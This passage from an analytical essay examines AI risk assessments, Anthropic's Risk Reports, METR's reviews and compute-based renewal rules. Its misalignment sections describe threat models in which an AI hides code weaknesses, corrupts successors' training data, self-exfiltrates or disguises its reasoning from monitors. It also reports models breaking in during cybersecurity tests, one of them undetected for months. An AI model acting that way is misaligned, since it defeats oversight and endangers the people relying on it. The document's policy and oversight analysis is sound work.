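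The November 2026 assessment may soon need this treatment too. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's to become available during 2027. If they lag Astra's November release by four to six months, they would arrive between March and May, long before the period to 2028 ends.

### Several paths to 2030

Some assessments look further ahead by describing several futures instead of forecasting one. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers three possibilities for the period up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The OECD describes four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

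These scenarios help planners separate measures that would be worthwhile in every scenario from those that would be worthwhile only in one. A hospital needs tested backups whether AI progress stalls or accelerates. A national reserve of staff to respond to thousands of simultaneous attacks may be worth paying for only if progress is fast. The longer time horizon also lets planners consider harms that take years to build up.

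But a government can't decide whether to pay for such a reserve using scenarios without probabilities. If the reserve costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of harm on the fastest path only, it is worth buying when that path has a probability above 10%. Scenarios are also almost impossible to score, because a set that runs from standstill to rapid acceleration will include whatever happens. The people who wrote it can't be wrong in the way the British officials were about political risk.

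The two methods work well together. An assessor can give probabilities for the next year or two, describe several paths beyond that, and name signs that would show which one is happening. The expert panel that estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and under rapid progress did part of this, since its estimates remain usable as the actual speed becomes clearer.

### The cost of a short forecast period

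The British record supports limiting judgements about what AI can do to short periods. The officials' expectations about automated hacking and movement through networks were roughly right at first but badly out of date within one to three years. If they had used the same evidence in 2023 to say that AI was unlikely to automate hacking by 2030, their forecast would have been much worse. An end date also gives readers a reason to look for a newer edition and lets anyone check the old one.

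Short assessment periods are much less suitable for harms and remedies that develop slowly. According to the 2023 paper, risks from combining AI with quantum computing, new materials or biotechnology would mostly appear after 2025, when its forecast ends. Short assessments can also miss growing dependence on chatbots and declining trust in evidence, because the change in any two-year period may be too small to notice. A series of such assessments could report little change each time while the total becomes large.

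An accurate forecast can mislead if it covers less time than the remedy takes. Suppose an old hospital system has a 2% chance of a serious break-in this year, the chance doubles every year, and replacing the system takes four years. The hospital starts the work once an official assessment shows an annual risk above 10%. A two-year assessment shows at most 4%, so the hospital waits. The next edition, two years later, shows 16%, and the new system is ready at the end of the sixth year. The hospital therefore uses the old system through the fifth and sixth years, when the annual risks are 32% and 64%, and the chance of at least one break-in over those two years is about 76%. A four-year assessment would have shown the 16% risk at the outset, and the new system would have been ready before the fifth year.

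The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. According to a January 2026 government plan cited on techUK's news pages, around 28% of the public sector's systems are outdated. Horne complained in November that organisations keep such systems running "for just one more year", which is easy to justify if nobody looks further ahead.

The period an assessment covers should therefore depend on the decision it informs as well as on how fast AI changes. A six-month forecast is enough for a bank that can alter its payment checks within a week. A ministry replacing the computers in its hospitals needs to look five to ten years ahead, even if only through rough scenarios. The NCSC already plans this way for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Nobody knows when such machines will exist, but changing the encryption takes many years, so the NCSC's timetable runs to 2035.

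## Company risk reports and rules for renewing them

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication. British officials instead set an end date for each assessment.

The August 2026 report came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July. It makes no formal forecast, but readers may have to rely on it until the next report, which could come as late as mid-February 2027. By then its evidence would be seven months old. If task horizons double every four months, they grow 3.4-fold in those seven months. If their growth has sped up as much as that of Anthropic's capability index, they might double every 2.1 months and grow tenfold.

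New models can require an earlier update. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the 30 days start only when it makes that determination, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

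### How the ratings changed

Anthropic first tried the format in a pilot on Claude Opus 4. It stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report 67 days later (Anthropic, 2025). The first regular Risk Report followed in February 2026. In a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

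In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low. A cybersecurity blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this rating because its best tests had saturated.

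The report also corrected an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded its own February judgement. That judgement had relied on a false belief about the safeguards and had not been made out of date by a new model. More frequent reports would therefore have helped only if someone had checked the filters.

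### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment in eight main claims. It considers the danger that an AI system used inside the company, or by another powerful organisation, deliberately does something that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the system might hide a weakness in code, corrupt the training data of its successors or copy itself to outside computers.

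thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how Anthropic breaks the risk into parts. In simplified form,

risk = sum of (probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

The sum has three terms, which cover misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances.

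Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. It thinks widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. thezvi finds that part of the case weak, because a model might misbehave precisely in the situations it can confidently distinguish from tests.

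Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. A model with these weaknesses would probably give itself away while planning sabotage.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on how likely the models are to have covert capabilities. As an invented example, suppose that models without such capabilities have a 1% probability of dangerous misalignment and that 10% of the harm gets past the safeguards. For models with covert capabilities, suppose the figures are 10% and 80%. Multiplying each pair gives risks of 0.1% and 8%. If there is a 2% chance that the models have covert capabilities, the weighted average is about 0.26%. If the chance is 10%,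 the average is about 0.89%, more than three times as high.

Anthropic's definition of the threat excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. An assessment of deliberate sabotage could therefore be right and still miss accidents like the one thezvi points to at OpenAI, in which models damaged the company's training process mostly as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires fastest

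METR responded to this argument on 20 October 2026, 97 days after the coverage date, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

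These judgements are compatible, because a model that can't carry out sabotage unnoticed poses little risk of it, even if nobody knows what it would do with greater abilities. But AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on removing their models' limitations, and a safety argument based on a model's weakness gets weaker as that research succeeds. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow. Safeguards become less effective over time too, but a company can strengthen them as its models improve.

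Models' limited ability to work without writing out their reasoning is the weakness that matters most here, and it may already be disappearing. OpenAI found that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the covert capabilities that Anthropic tests for. An argument that was sound for Mythos 5 therefore needs new evidence for its successors, even if they behave just as well in every other test.

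Anthropic's policy allows a developer's case to rely heavily on capability limits at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer is expected to add restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence about the models' tendencies. None of these yet seems strong enough to support the case alone. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither capability tests nor exercises in which auditors search for planted misalignment strongly support companies' claims that their alignment assessments are reliable.

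The best evidence about monitoring comes from break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. One in April went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Another happened in January, before Anthropic published its February report, but the company found the transcripts only while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic therefore made its February rating without knowing about the January break-in, though this doesn't show that the rating was wrong about catastrophes.

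### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic's argument about automated research has a more explicit trigger. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if capabilities progress twice as fast as before, AI could plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

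Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If better methods and more computing power together normally increase effective compute ninefold each year, doubling the rate would increase it by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Writing about the August report, thezvi says that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, so a trigger based on that index alone could have missed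 most of the difference.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had seen extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is hard to settle because METR's study of the company's speedup gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, and a doubled rate of progress lies well inside it.

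Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Under the revision, a constant rate of progress does not count as crossing it, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The change is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect research that speeds itself up. But thezvi objects that a company under pressure to release models will find reasons to loosen any inconvenient rule, and should need much stronger evidence to do so when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic could answer this objection by applying both the old and new definitions in one report.

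Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong safety argument, or if all its relevant competitors have stronger protections. Most of its other plans are public goals rather than commitments. This flexibility is a central target of criticism in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because earlier versions of the policy made promises that people relied on. Anthropic replies that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development. That may be true, but under this policy a failed safety argument leads mainly to a new assessment and might not stop development.

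### When rules require a new assessment

The simplest rule is to renew a risk report at fixed intervals, but this doesn't account for how much models have changed. Under other rules, a new release, growth in computing power or a test result triggers renewal. Laws and company frameworks combine these rules in different ways.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must update the risk report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They must also update the report if they have reason to believe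 their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute.

The Code also requires companies to define tiers of risk and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts are valuable because officials could later score them for accuracy. But each company defines its own tiers, so the forecasts may not be comparable, and the Code requires companies to publish summaries at most.

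California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Federal law might override some of these requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that critics say would replace significant parts of state law.

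OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from using fixed increases in compute to trigger new tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its April 2025 version applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions rely on regular early warning tests, with an alert level low enough to leave time before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic used a fourfold increase in effective compute, or a set period of improvements after training, as its trigger until it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

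| Rule | Time to a new assessment at ninefold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold effective compute (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, before 2026) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Fixed interval of six months | 6 months | 6 months |

The older rules, which were tied to effective compute, would have adapted automatically to faster progress. With a fixed six-month interval, effective compute can grow threefold between reports at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. But effective compute is hard to measure, and a better tool or a new way of using an old model can add capability without another training run. A trigger based on test results tracks the risk more closely, but it fails if the test saturates or the model recognises that it is being tested.

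### Compute thresholds in law

Laws also use raw training compute to define which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which exposes a weakness in California's threshold. If Anthropic counts the same stages of training as the law does, the requirement to publish a report with each frontier model doesn't cover those models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The company would still have to maintain a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

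The gap grows as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ after

log(10) / log(6) ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. A model with that capability would then fall to the European threshold too. At the lower and upper estimates of fourfold and twentyfold a year, the time would be about 20 months or nine months.

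Lowering the compute threshold regularly would help, but it would also cover more harmless models. Compute is still useful for identifying companies that need scrutiny, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But low compute is a poor reason to leave a model untested. A law could cover every model that either exceeds the compute threshold or matches the test results of models already covered. Limits based on pretraining loss would need a similar second condition.

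### Open-weight models as a clock

Even a sound assessment of a closed model says little about how long its safeguards will protect the public. Once a closed model has a dangerous capability, the lag of open-weight models gives a rough date by which anyone may be able to use that capability without the original developer's filters or monitoring:

expected date = date of the first closed model with the capability + open-weight lag

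The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a capability first appeared in GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, open-weight models would reach it around mid-February 2027 with the first lag, or between mid-May and mid-June with the second.

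The difference probably comes partly from what the tests measure. Developers of open models can train them for popular general benchmarks and on closed models' answers, but a long cyberattack requires many correct steps in an unfamiliar network. Open models may therefore score well on general benchmarks before they can carry out such an attack.

The measured lag can also depend on timing. If open-weight developers release a major model every four months, and each is three months behind on the day it appears, the lag grows to seven months just before the next release. A measurement in December may therefore be much smaller than one in October, even if the long-run average is unchanged. Including closed models with restricted access or only internal use also makes the lag longer.

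For decisions about cybersecurity, six to seven months is the better central estimate of the lag, because it comes from tests of the relevant skills. A hospital deciding when its defences must be ready should still plan for closer to three months, since a single strong release could close much of the gap. Neither figure necessarily applies to biology. Both figures assume that nobody steals the closed model's weights, which would reduce the lag to almost nothing.

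The lag also affects the safety argument for a closed model, because a company might argue that the model's marginal risk is small if an equally capable open model is already available. Anthropic's policy requires the company to state the absolute risk even then. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must also get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

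### How often to repeat the work

Frequent reassessment can make each assessment worse. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough work and better methods. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and outside readers also need time to examine it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let c be the cost of a full assessment and let the yearly rate of expected harm from relying on an old one rise by a for each year since it was made. With an interval of T years, the average yearly cost is

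c / T + a × T / 2

which is lowest when T = √(2c / a). If an assessment costs $5 million and a is $40 million, the best interval is six months. If progress makes the danger grow twice as fast, the best interval falls to about 4.2 months. Halving it to three months would be too frequent under these assumptions, but if the danger grows exponentially or jumps with a new model, waiting even 4.2 months could be too long.

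Renewing only the parts of an assessment that are likely to have changed takes less work. A company could test every major model, including internal ones, for covert capabilities and the ability to automate research, and repeat its full study of physical security less often. It would need to record which test result would reopen each claim. For example, Anthropic's main claim about misalignment could lapse when a model reaches a stated score on tests of hidden reasoning.

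### Who checks the assessment

Anthropic knows more about its models than any outsider, but it profits from releasing them. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access and computing credits. METR's reviews have been useful because they identified unsupported conclusions, and because preparing for one review led Anthropic to discover the January break-in.

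METR's October review of the misalignment argument was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence when they see only what the company chose to write down than when they can search its records themselves.

Anthropic has since promised to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people can check the few claims an approval depends on. They could inspect monitoring logs,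 repeat the tests of covert capabilities, and look for internal models that should have triggered an update.

Comparing companies would provide another check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Using the same period makes it harder for a company to look safer just because its report is older. But Redwood Research points out that METR also relied on claims about the reliability of alignment assessments, so even an independent reviewer can miss the same problems as the company.

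Anthropic's written policy gives reviewers more freedom than METR had in October. Under its formal review process, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their criticisms. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, the policy requires one only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and METR already finds it plausible that the July models had. An outside reviewer should therefore make or confirm that decision, since otherwise Anthropic can avoid a required review by judging that its own model is below the threshold.
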